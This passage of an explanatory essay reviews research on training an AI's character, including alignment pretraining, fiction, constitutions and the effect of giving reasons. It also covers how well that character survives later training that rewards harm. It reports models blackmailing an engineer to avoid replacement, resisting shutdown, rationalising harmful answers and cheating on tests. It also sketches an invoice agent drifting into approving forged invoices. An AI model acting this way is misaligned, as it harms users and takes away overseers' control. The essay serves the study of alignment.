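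In training, statements of identity worked better than procedures such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by…" in all four models. In prompts, personas carried over best when their wording named something the agent could do. These findings come from different tasks and may not conflict, but they suggest that a sentence that works well in Mara's prompt may not work well in her training data. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had asked for. An auditor with that preference might be tempted by a bonus for clearing the queue by Friday.

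### Stories much earlier in training

Some researchers introduce a character before the model is trained as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with generated documents making up about 1% of the training text. The documents described AI systems that face a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and either resist it or give in.

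The researchers then gave each model similar situations with two possible actions. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. On questions that none of the documents covered, the rates were 6% and 40%. After both groups received the same assistant training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were 9% and 34%. Adding the documents during only the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

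However, fiction did much worse than these documents, most of which read like short articles. In one mixture, the researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful companion for Huckleberry Finn. In another, they wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity. Tice and colleagues suggest that the articles resembled the test situations more closely, and that the stories devoted many of their words to scenery and other characters. Both explanations would apply to Mara's autobiography, which covers her childhood before it describes a forged invoice.

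Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with fiction in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked at Anthropic with larger models, and tested them in dilemmas such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Training on both documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also added about 12,000 stories about how a character copes with self-criticism or a difficult conversation. Many of these described everyday situations, such as an awkward chat with a user, but adding them reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

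These stories may have worked because they narrated a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. This explanation would fit the spreadsheet experiment, in which narration alone changed the model's choices. But the two projects used different models, tests and amounts of text, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked equally well.

They also found that a model trained on documents about Claude gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model trained on documents about Mara could likewise learn that she would not approve a forged invoice and still approve one itself.

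### Giving reasons instead of a past

The character described in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has no invented childhood or former employer. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses this 20,000-word account of values and character in both supervised and reinforcement learning. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with reasons for acting in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* does say, however, that it may be "actively desirable" to encourage some human-like qualities.

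Mara's story supports honesty with an event that made her care about false accounts. A constitution can support it with the argument that lenders and employees lose money when they rely on such accounts. A supplier can truthfully tell the agent that the event never happened, but this does not weaken that argument.

Some evidence suggests that a trained value generalizes better when the training examples include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declines to do something unethical in dilemmas much like those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant only advises users on their own dilemmas, reduced the rate equally well.

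*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026) compared bare rules with the same rules accompanied by the values behind them. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. But Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with and without reasons when later training rewarded breaking them. The reason they tested, that following the rules served American interests, was odd, so a better one might have held up longer.

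### When later training rewards the opposite

Those experiments mainly tested durability. Khursheed and colleagues trained the model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that told it, among other things, to avoid harm and never cheat on a test. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained ones to 60%. By 120 steps there was little difference between them. The delay was about as long in a version whose constitution didn't mention harm, so a rule against harm can't explain it. Putting the constitution back in the prompt afterwards didn't restore the refusals.

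The character affected the models' reasoning even when it didn't prevent a harmful answer. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

Other traits held up better. After the same training, lying on a separate honesty test barely rose in the character-trained models compared with the original. In another experiment, rewarding the models for cheating on programming tasks taught all of them to cheat on similar tasks, but the character-trained ones still cheated less on short written exercises. The new training seems to have overridden the character most on the tasks it directly targeted.

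A character can persist when later training agrees with it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the effect of added documents may not keep even its direction after later training. In one result from Tice and colleagues, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pre-training chose the harmful action 21% of the time after assistant training, compared with 34% for models without the added documents.

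An accounts agent could receive the unfavourable kind of training without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm fine-tunes Mara's agent each month on its own successful work, and counts an invoice as successful if the agent clears it quickly and nobody complains. A forged invoice that the agent clears quickly would count as a success if nobody noticed the fraud. The agent could then start approving forged invoices without forgetting Mara, and its reasoning might explain, in her voice, why one was only a timing difference.
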